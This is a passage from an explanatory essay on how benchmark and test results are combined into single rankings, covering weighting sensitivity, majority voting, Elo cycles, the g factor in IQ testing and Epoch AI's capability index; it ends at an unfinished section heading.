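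Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and changing the noise reversed the order of at most about 12% of pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six more varied tests, including mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and changing the noise could reverse 54% of pairs. Some tests could lose nearly all their weight in these calculations, but even when every test kept at least half of its weight, one of the leaderboard's top 100 models could move about 45 places.

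The correlation was weaker for win rates, at 0.61, perhaps partly because some of those benchmarks had missing scores that Zhang and Hardt had to estimate. In more than half of the benchmarks, adding weaker models could still move a leading model by at least half the length of the list.

Some trade-off between varied tests and stable rankings is unavoidable, because weights matter only where the tests disagree. A benchmark that covers a wide range of abilities is therefore likely to be sensitive to its weights. Tests can also disagree because of noise, and Zhang and Hardt suggest that the Open LLM Leaderboard's low entry requirements let in less reliable models. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims that a model is the best available, still treats the link between varied tests and unstable rankings as an open question.

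Adding tests does not necessarily help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) removed each of nine AI agent benchmarks in turn and found that the results relied heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which had the most runs, the widest range of scores and the highest signal-to-noise ratio. Grouping tasks into benchmarks can also hide disagreement between tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a single statistical component explained 67% of the variance across benchmarks but only 32% across individual tasks.

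### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to cope with every possible combination of rankings. Real tests may never produce the troublesome ones.

No collection of the coin games from the start can produce a majority cycle. A cycle among three agents requires each of them to come last in some game, and Agent One, which always guesses one head, never does. If each coin lands heads with probability *p*, Agent One does better than Agent Zero when *p* is above one third and better than Agent Two when *p* is below two thirds. With an odd number of games, the agent that does best in the game with the middle value of *p* also beats each of the others in a majority of games.

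The general condition is that the rankings are single-peaked, which means that the candidates can be placed along one line so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. Here the line runs from Agent Zero through Agent One to Agent Two. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

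Gordienko and colleagues tested how often this condition holds. Using HELM's results for MMLU, they paired 83 sets of models with 42 sets of criteria, for 3,486 combinations. The criteria were four ways of scoring accuracy, plus speed and answer length. Rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations. This was true of 99% of combinations whose criteria all measured accuracy and 33% of those that included speed or length.

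The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks because the four accuracy scores differ only in how strictly they match an answer's wording, so they are nearly one criterion counted several times. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of models grows. With three criteria, rankings within a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models (random rankings would be single-peaked 78% of the time), but only 23% of the time for nine models.

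Results were worse on two collections of datasets for comparing machine-learning classifiers. The condition held on 7 of 63 datasets in PMLB, where the criteria were accuracy and two kinds of robustness. It held on none of the 80 datasets in OpenML, where the criteria were accuracy and two computing times.

Majority voting can still work without the condition. It gave a complete and consistent ranking on 40 of the OpenML datasets. On another 21, one classifier beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a cycle. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every classifier outside it. This produced a shortlist on 18 of them, though it doesn't rank the classifiers within the shortlist.

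The voters in this study were criteria applied to the same questions. The results therefore show that rankings by accuracy and speed often combine into a single ranking, but they don't show whether rankings from tests of different abilities would do the same.

### Cycles in direct competition

Cycles also arise when agents play against each other, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a single rating and uses the ratings to predict results. If A beats B with probability *p*, Elo assumes that the log-odds of A winning, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal A's rating minus B's, up to a choice of scale.

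*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that any complete table of log-odds splits into differences between ratings and a cyclic remainder that the ratings leave out. A player's rating is its average log-odds against all players, including itself at zero. Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 2, B beats C with log-odds of 2, and C beats A with log-odds of 1. The ratings are 1/3 for A, 0 for B and −1/3 for C.

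| Pair | Actual log-odds | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B against C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The remainder is a pure cycle in which each player has the same advantage over the next. Elo in effect keeps the ratings and discards this cycle. The ratings give A about a 66% chance of beating C, but C wins 73% of their games.

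Balduzzi and colleagues found the same fault in results from eight Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extension of Elo, which gives each player two more numbers to represent cycles, predicted the right favourite in all three.

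Elo ratings also depend on who else is playing. In rock-paper-scissors, all three players get the same rating, but adding a second scissors player raises rock's rating and lowers paper's. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a correction called Nash averaging, which scores each player against a mixture of players that nobody can beat on average. Identical players split a single share of the mixture, so adding a copy doesn't change the scores. But a small change in the results can change the mixture sharply. When Balduzzi and colleagues used a version of the method to reweight 54 Atari games, human performance tied with the best programs of the time, which had looked better than human on the usual measures.

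*On the Limitations of Elo*, a later paper by Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), shows that Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. In its example, the first of three players has a slight edge over both others, and the second almost always beats the third. Suppose the first wins 60% of its games against each opponent, and the second wins 95% against the third. If every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks players by their total wins. In each round of three games, the first player averages 1.2 wins and the second 1.35, so the second gets the higher rating despite losing to the first more often than not. Without the third player, Elo would rate the first higher. The paper proposes a system with two numbers per player that ranks this example correctly.

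How much cycles matter seems to vary with skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, sampled about 1,000 agents in each of nine real games. They found the widest cycles among middling players and few among the very strong or very weak, so a diagram with skill on the vertical axis looks like a spinning top. Middling players can have many different weaknesses that different opponents can exploit, while the best players have few. Go has a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. Some games do not fit the pattern, including Blotto, in which players divide their troops among several battlefields.

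*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess between people. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), however, found that in some of the cases Czarnecki and colleagues had classed as spinning tops, including a league of agents trained to play StarCraft II, the number of cyclic relations was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in board games such as Hex. Where the spinning-top pattern holds, a single rating can separate a beginner from a champion, but it predicts poorly which of two middling players will win.

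## How human intelligence tests arrive at one score

The more an AI benchmark's tests differ in how they rank the models, the less stable its overall ranking tends to be. Tests of human ability differ less in how they rank people than one might expect. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and picturing a shape from another side. Because of this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, an IQ test can add up results from very different tasks without the total depending much on how each task is weighted.

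### From test scores to the g factor

Researchers measure the strength of the pattern with a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and 0 when they show neither tendency. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in the early 1900s, proposed that every test measures one general ability, which he called *g*, plus something specific to that test.

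Factor analysis, which researchers now also apply to AI models, works backwards from the correlations to a small number of unobserved factors. Suppose every test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the mean) of 1. The simplest version then gives a person's score on a test as

score = loading × g + remainder.

Each test has its own loading, and the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If three tests have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, their loadings must be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of variance in the test's scores that g explains, here 64%, 49% and 36%. One factor can fit most sets of three tests, but four tests have six correlations and only four loadings, so one factor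 may not fit them.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities and measurement error.

An IQ score is simpler than an estimate of g. The examiner adds up the test scores and rescales the total so that the population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores* gives the example of someone who scores 110, 120 and 118 on three tests. The average is 116, but the composite is 119 because averaging 116 across three imperfectly correlated tests is rarer than scoring 116 on one. Weighting the tests 0.5, 1 and 2 instead of equally raises the composite by one point, to 120.

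An IQ score describes how unusual a person's total is compared with other people's. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal on that scale, but they may not represent equal differences in ability. IQ is therefore closer to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness without measuring the differences between them, than to Celsius.

### Two kinds of hierarchy

Factor analysis can also find factors that only some tests share, such as verbal or spatial ability. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* explains that these group factors still correlate with each other, which is why g is placed above them. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test results and in 1993 arranged abilities in three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning, acquired knowledge and memory in the middle,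 and g at the top. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability, and verbal ability has a loading of 0.9 on g, the test's loading on g is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

This hierarchy sorts abilities by how general they are, but it doesn't rank people. Someone can accept all three of Carroll's levels and still not know whether to rank a person who reasons well but knows little above one who knows a lot but reasons poorly. A teacher can also rank pupils by their total marks without believing that the marks reflect any underlying factors.

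Even when the g factor is strong, most pairs of people can't be ranked by dominance, which requires one person to score higher on every test. Suppose ten tests all correlate at 0.5, so that g explains half the variance in each, and two people are chosen at random. The difference between their scores on each test is the sum of a part due to g, which is the same on every test, and a part specific to that test. The first person scores higher on every test if the g part, measured in their favour, is larger than each of the ten specific parts, measured in the other person's favour. If scores are normally distributed, these eleven parts are independent and have the same distribution, so the probability that the g part is the largest is 1/11.

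The second person has the same chance of winning everything, so dominance ranks 2/11 of pairs, or about 18%, compared with one pair in 512 if the tests were uncorrelated. The total score also ranks the other 82%, but only by weighing one person's lead on some tests against the other's lead on the rest.

### Why the weights usually matter little

Individual Psychometrics gives a formula for the correlation between two composite scores, A and B, when every test has the same standard deviation:

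correlation of A and B = (sum of correlations between A's tests and B's tests) / √(sum within A × sum within B).

Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and someone splits them into two halves of five. The 25 correlations between the halves add up to 12.5. Within each half, the five correlations of 1 between each test and itself and the twenty correlations of 0.5 between different tests, with each pair counted twice, add up to 15. The two halves' total scores therefore correlate at 12.5/15, or about 0.83, even though they have no test in common. If the tests were uncorrelated, the totals would correlate at 0/5, or 0.

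If each half has *k* tests and every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the formula becomes *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Adding tests raises its value towards 1 as long as *r* is above zero.

| Correlation between tests | 5 tests in each half | 10 in each half | 50 in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Putting all the weight on either half of the tests is an extreme change. A milder change, counting five of the ten tests three times as heavily as the other five, gives a score that correlates at 0.99 with the equally weighted total.

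The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a general result of this kind in 1938. As Wainer (1976) summarises it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, virtually any way of weighting variables gives the same prediction if there are enough of them and they correlate positively. Each variable must be scored so that higher is better. Wainer advises putting the variables on a common scale and adding them up. He quotes a colleague who says that test makers have done this since the Army Alpha, an American test from the First World War.

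### People who still change places

*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes that rank order "remains almost constant" whatever the weights. That may be true of a group as a whole, but individuals' ranks can still change considerably with a correlation of 0.83.

Two composite scores can rank the same two people in opposite orders. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of random pairs this happens to is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the composites, divided by 180 degrees. For a correlation of 0.83, the angle is about 34 degrees, so 19% of pairs change places when the examiner switches from one half of the tests to the other. Even at a correlation of 0.99, about 5% do. With no correlation, the angle is 90 degrees and half of all pairs change places, as they would by chance.

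Most pairs of people who change order from one half of the tests to the other have similar scores. When two people are 5 IQ points apart on one half, their order reverses on the other about 36% of the time. When they are 30 points apart, it reverses less than 2% of the time. People who score 130 on one half average 125 on the other, and about two thirds of them score between 117 and 133.

People's rankings also shift when they retake a test later. Breit and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, use a correlation of 0.80 between occasions as the minimum for decisions about individuals. Adults' scores meet this standard over more than five years, but children's meet it only after age seven and over short intervals. At a correlation of exactly 0.80, about one in five pairs of people would change order between the two occasions.

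The case for ignoring weights is weakest when someone has to choose among the best candidates. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) uses the example of graduate admissions. Any weights favour an applicant with an entrance exam score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 over one with 400 and 2.5. The hard cases are applicants with a high score and low grades, or the reverse. Once the committee sets aside every applicant whom another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other, higher scores always go with lower grades among those who remain, even if the two correlate positively among all applicants.

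McClelland calculates how much the correlation between attributes matters, using an example in which the right weights for two attributes are three to one. If the attributes are uncorrelated, equally weighted scores still correlate at 0.89 with the correctly weighted ones and account for 79% of their variance. If the attributes correlate at −0.93, a plausible figure for options that don't dominate each other, equally weighted scores account for only about 12%. Wilks's result requires positive correlations, so it doesn't apply to such options.

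### What might cause the correlations

At least four competing explanations differ on whether a g score measures something that exists in each person's mind. In the most common account, one general ability affects performance on every test. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes this as treating g as a cause of test performance. The alternative is to treat g as a consequence of test performance, just as a country's score on the Human Development Index results from its health, education and income rather than causing them.

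Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike, both early critics of Spearman, proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, or "bonds", and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 independent bonds, each test uses a random 500 of them, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the bonds it uses. Any two tests will share about 250 bonds, half of what each uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would have the same correlations as if a general ability explained half the variance in each, although this example includes no general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that on this view the positive manifold is essentially an artefact of measurement, because tests that measured only one process each would not correlate, but that such pure tests seem impossible to develop.

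A third account, mutualism, is that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning makes new words easier to work out. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests again about a year and a half later. People who started with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than two rival models, one of them based on g.

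Mutualism also implies that g should explain more as children develop. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade and found that loadings on g stayed about the same. This counts somewhat against mutualism, though much of the mutual reinforcement between abilities could happen before children start school.

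Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a newer version of the sampling idea. According to *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap*, a small number of executive processes, such as updating what one holds in mind and ignoring distractions, limit performance on many different tasks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that strength in one executive process cannot make up for weakness in another, whereas specific skills within the same domain can compensate for each other. If a verbal puzzle requires both an executive step and a verbal step, and a person manages the first 50% of the time and the second 90% of the time, they will solve it about 45% of the time, and perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50%.

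| Explanation | Why tests correlate | What a g score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One general ability affects every test | An attribute each person has to some degree |
| Sampled bonds | Tests share many small processes | An average over whichever processes the tests use |
| Mutual reinforcement | Abilities help each other grow | The overall level that a person's abilities have reached |
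| Process overlap | Many tests need the same few executive processes | A summary of several separate limits |

Whichever explanation is right, researchers calculate g from differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no g factor, but people would reason just as well. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the theory of general intelligence involves interpreting this group statistic as something inside each person. Only the common-cause account supports that interpretation. In the other three, each person has many processes or abilities, and g exists only as a pattern across a population.

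If test scores had a common cause, people would have a natural complete order by how much of it each person has, though a test could only estimate each person's place in that order. On the other accounts, one person can be stronger in some processes and weaker in others, so a single score has to weight the processes. The correlations alone cannot show which account is right, because the 1,000 bonds and a single ability can produce the same correlations.

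### Whether g explains less among high scorers

Spearman noticed that scores on different tests seemed to correlate less strongly among more able people. Hernández-Orallo reports in *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal-ability group. If ten tests had these correlations, ranking people by five of the tests instead of the other five would reverse the order of about 10% of pairs of people in the low-ability group and 20% in the normal-ability group.

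In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, Blum and Holling (2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises. The effect is often modest. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. A single component explained 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) found a difference in the same direction among British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, but it was mostly not statistically significant.

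The dispute is mainly about what causes the difference. Weak general processes may hold back everything a person does, as process overlap theory would suggest, while people without such weaknesses can vary more from one skill to another. Alternatively, able people may find ordinary test questions so easy that they need little general intelligence to answer them. Hernández-Orallo cites an experiment in which Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group, whose scores then correlated with one another more strongly than those of the less able group.

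The effect could also be purely statistical. The psychologist Arthur Jensen pointed out that high-ability groups often vary less. Suppose ten tests correlate at 0.5, and a researcher picks a group with half the variance in g but everything else the same. The correlation drops to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, although g works the same way in everyone. Totals from the two halves of the tests then correlate at 0.71 instead of 0.83, and they rank about a quarter of pairs of people in opposite orders.

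Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, used a simulation to show that low motivation, illness or confusion about language could also produce the pattern. Someone who is ill on the day does badly on every test, which makes the low scores look more alike. In Hernández-Orallo's simulation, which used simple artificial agents, the pattern did not appear, and there was a very slight tendency the other way.

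If tests correlate less in a selected group, the choice of tests will affect rankings within that group more, whether the weaker correlations come from a different mental structure or just a narrower range of ability.

### Time limits

IQ tests also weight speed against accuracy. Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022), in *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, write that the first modern intelligence test, devised by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon in France, had no time limit. The questions became progressively harder, and the score was the level at which a child began to fail. Strict time limits were introduced in the 1910s with tests given to large groups, such as the Army Alpha, because an examiner cannot keep a whole room waiting for the slowest person.

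Suppose one person answers two questions a minute but can solve only the first 20, while another answers one a minute and can solve the first 30. The first person wins 20 to 15 with a 15-minute limit but loses 30 to 20 with a 40-minute limit. They tie at 20 minutes, as the steady agent and the explorer do at cycle 640.

In 1926 Thorndike and his colleagues wrote that existing tests combined level and speed "in unknown amounts", and recommended measuring them separately. Tatel and colleagues combined 142 studies, with 26,848 participants in total, to examine how much time limits matter for Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns that many psychologists treat as one of the best measures of g. The test's correlation with perceptual speed differed by as much as 0.34 between versions, and its correlation with spatial ability by as much as 0.26. People may use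 different strategies when the test is shorter or faster, so changing the limit can change which abilities the score reflects.

A short time limit also rules out some kinds of questions. In an early experiment by Thorndike, people took six or seven minutes on average to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A reliable score requires many problems, but a ten-minute test would have room for only one of this kind.

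A few tests have exact rules for how speed counts. The American study that Bardach and colleagues used included a card-sorting task with up to five points for accuracy and five for reaction time, but children received speed points only if they sorted more than 80% of the cards correctly. If accuracy points are proportional to accuracy, a fast child with 82% accuracy might get 4.1 points for accuracy and 4 for speed, a total of 8.1. A slow child with 90% accuracy might get 4.5 and 1, a total of 5.5. Raising the threshold to 85% would remove the fast child's speed points and put the slow child ahead by 5.5 to 4.1.

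Even without time limits, an IQ test lasts a few hours at most, and nothing the person does afterwards affects the score. Someone who would take months to master a subject but end up ahead of everyone else gets no credit for it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that general ability predicts later results, including academic achievement, job performance, income and health. These results are evidence that the score is useful, but they aren't used to calculate it.

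### Intelligence and patience

Psychologists measure patience separately, by studying delay discounting, which is how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. In *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*, Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020) analysed data from 1,206 American adults who made choices about imaginary money. The first choice might be between $100 today and $200 in a month. Anyone who took the $100 was next offered $50 today, and anyone who preferred to wait was offered $150. Five such choices give a close estimate of the amount today that the person values as much as $200 in a month. The study used six delays, from one month to ten years, and two delayed rewards, $200 and $40,000.

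Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, so more intelligent people tend to be somewhat more willing to wait. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports similar correlations in large later studies, from about 0.17 to 0.31 ignoring the sign. Yeh and colleagues found that patience correlated with g at 0.21 for the smaller reward and 0.25 for the larger one.

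Yeh and colleagues doubt how far the earlier meta-analysis applies to people in general, because more than half of its studies were of children and many of the others were of special groups such as psychiatric patients. Part of the association in their own data also seems to reflect social background. The average correlation between discounting and the cognitive tests related to it dropped from 0.18 to 0.12 after they controlled for income and education. In a factor analysis, the two measures of discounting formed a separate factor. With similar controls and 1,196 participants, *Investigating associations of delay discounting with brain structure* found no significant link between discounting and either working memory or memory for events.

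A correlation of 0.23 means that IQ accounts for about 5% of the variance in patience. In a random pair of people, the one with the higher IQ is more patient about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if IQ and patience were unrelated. IQ is a poor measure of patience, so anyone who considers patience part of intelligence has to test it separately.

The weak correlation does not show that patience should be left out. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, a test of sustained attention loaded at only 0.37 on the component used to measure g, and psychologists still class it as a cognitive test. Unlike that test, though, a choice between $100 now and $110 in a year has no correct answer until someone sets a standard.

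*Four converging measures of temporal discounting* (2015), a study of 99 university students, included a score with such a standard, counting only the choices in which waiting was better at ordinary interest rates. Students with higher intelligence scored better on this measure too. But marking answers this way requires the examiner to choose an interest rate, which again means choosing a discount factor. Waiting a year for the $110 is correct at 5% interest but a mistake at 15%.

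Anyone who adds patience to an IQ test must also decide how much it counts. Consider a test with ten parts that correlate with each other at 0.5, and a measure of patience that correlates with their total at 0.23. Adding patience as an eleventh part with equal weight would change the order of only about 4% of pairs of people. Giving it as much weight as the other ten parts combined would change the order of about 21%.

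## How AI capability indices produce one number

Everyone who takes an IQ test gets much the same tasks, but no single set of tasks suits every AI model. Old models score zero on today's hardest benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. To compare models released years apart, a researcher has to link scores from different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind the index.

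### One ability for each model

The method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. Each AI model gets one number, its ability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. The predicted score is near 0% when ability is far below difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and near 100% when ability is far above. The slope sets how fast the score climbs in between. Epoch AI explains that models are likely to quickly max out a benchmark with a steep curve, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range of ability.

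Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and a hard one has difficulty 2 and slope 2. The formula gives these scores for two models.

| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |

A third model tested only on the hard benchmark can go on the same scale. If it scores 27%, its ability is 2 + ln(0.27/0.73)/2, or about 1.5, and its predicted score on the easy benchmark is 82%.

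Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses each model's best score on each benchmark and rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing earns zero. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the published numbers are values of *C* rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, gets 150.

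### Weights that nobody sets directly

The index weights its benchmarks unequally, even though it has no list of weights. If the difficulties and slopes of the two benchmarks above are fixed, and Model X scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, the first score alone would imply an ability of 2 and the second an ability of 1. The ability that minimises the squared errors is about 1.24. It is closer to 1 because, for a model at this level, the predicted score changes faster with ability on the hard benchmark than on the easy one. Benchmarks with steep curves and a difficulty near the model's own level have the most influence on its estimated ability.

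Such weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model Y scores 79% on the easy benchmark and 19% on the hard one. Model X has the higher plain average, 50% to 49%, but Model Y has the higher fitted ability, about 1.29 to 1.24. Using the plain average is also a choice of weights, because it counts the two benchmarks equally.

Someone also has to decide which benchmarks to include. When Epoch introduced the index, it planned to let users compute a version from their own subset, in case they disagreed with its selection.

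### What a point on the index means

Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to all abilities and difficulties leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit involves the same two kinds of change, so within this statistical model, differences in ability have a meaningful size.

That size depends on having chosen a logistic curve in *C*. Define *A* as e^*C* and *B* as e^*D*. The predicted score then becomes

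score = *A*^α/(*A*^α + *B*^α).

*C* and *A* give identical predictions, so no benchmark result could show which is the better measure of ability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have gained about 0.55 units of *C* a year, which is linear growth. The same gain multiplies *A* by e^0.55, or about 1.7, every year, which is exponential growth. Both scales always rank the models in the same order, but progress speeds up only when it is measured by *A*.

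To make the numbers easier to grasp, Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit. OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a unit above GPT-4. They admit that people's intuitions about such gaps are vague, and that it is unclear how much to trust them.

### Claudiness

The method assumes that a single number captures what a model can do, "which is of course not the case", as Ho and colleagues write. They made this assumption because it was the simplest to try, and it works fairly well. The fitted curves explain 71% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. But most of these scores were also used to fit the curves, so the figures don't show how well the index would predict results on a new kind of test.

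The prediction errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

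Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models differ apart from general capability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component is close to the index. The second, nicknamed "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. The method makes the two components uncorrelated, so a model's overall score does not predict its Claudiness. A high Claudiness value is better only for someone who prioritizes coding over mathematics.

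A second component that explains little overall can still decide close comparisons. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. On the mathematics version, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. Someone buying a model to write software would therefore reverse the main index's ranking of the two.

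The two-point lead is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for several earlier models are about three to five points wide. A model's score can also change even if the model isn't retested, because new results alter the fitted difficulties and slopes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra 169 and Fable 5.1 166. Both scores differ from Lee's, though the order is the same.

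### Whether AI models have a general factor

A single index is easier to defend if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on IQ tests. Epoch AI found this pattern across 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Individual benchmarks correlated with the index at a median of 0.90, which Epoch AI notes is expected because the index is computed from them. The lowest correlation was 0.46.

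Factor analyses of language models have found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Ilić found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). Such findings differ partly because researchers study different sets of models, which change as companies release new ones.

Combining results on individual questions into benchmark totals also averages away much of the disagreement between them before anyone looks for a general factor. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings that show this. An analysis of individual questions found about five times as many dimensions as an analysis of benchmark totals, and language models with identical overall accuracy gave conflicting results on 16% to 66% of the questions.

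The correlations may also reflect when the models were released more than how ability is structured. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Epoch warns of the same effect in its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, and general capability rises with both release date and the computing power used in training.

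A simple case shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a part that depends only on the model's release year and a part specific to that benchmark, and that the specific parts are unrelated. If the year part has variance *v* and each specific part has variance 1, any two benchmarks correlate at *v*/(*v* + 1), so a *v* of about 2.1 produces a correlation of 0.68. But among models from the same year, the correlation would be zero, and which model ranked higher would depend on the benchmark chosen.

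Real benchmarks are unlikely to be that extreme, but medians taken across several years cannot show how close they come. The index is most reliable when it ranks a new model above one from two years earlier, but most arguments about which model is smarter are about competing models released within a few months of each other. In Ho and colleagues' results, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the usual rate.

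Showing that more computing power causes the correlations would not settle what the general factor is, because training with more computing power and data could improve either one general ability that every benchmark uses or hundreds of separate skills at once. Either would produce the same correlations, just as a single mental ability and 1,000 separate bonds can produce the same correlations between people's test scores. One difference is that an AI company can deliberately weaken the correlations by training a model heavily on code and little else.

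### Profiles of abilities

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have worked since 2025 on an alternative that doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. They rate how much each question demands on several separate scales, such as reasoning and knowledge, rather than inferring its difficulty from how many models fail it. Each model gets a profile with one ability score per scale, which is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

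Suppose one model has a level of 4 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge, and another has 3 for each. The first is more likely to solve a logic puzzle that requires 4 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge, because the second falls short on reasoning. The second is more likely to answer a history question that requires 1 for reasoning and 3 for knowledge. An index that ranks one model above the other would mispredict one of these results, whereas the models' profiles predict both. The profiles don't rank these two models, because each is stronger in one ability. A third model with levels of 4 and 3 would rank above both.

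Profiles also require someone to choose the scales and define the levels. Splitting reasoning into three kinds could reveal a weakness that the combined scale had hidden, so that one system no longer dominates another. Anyone who needs a single ranking still has to decide how much each ability counts and how to combine them.

### Ten equal domains

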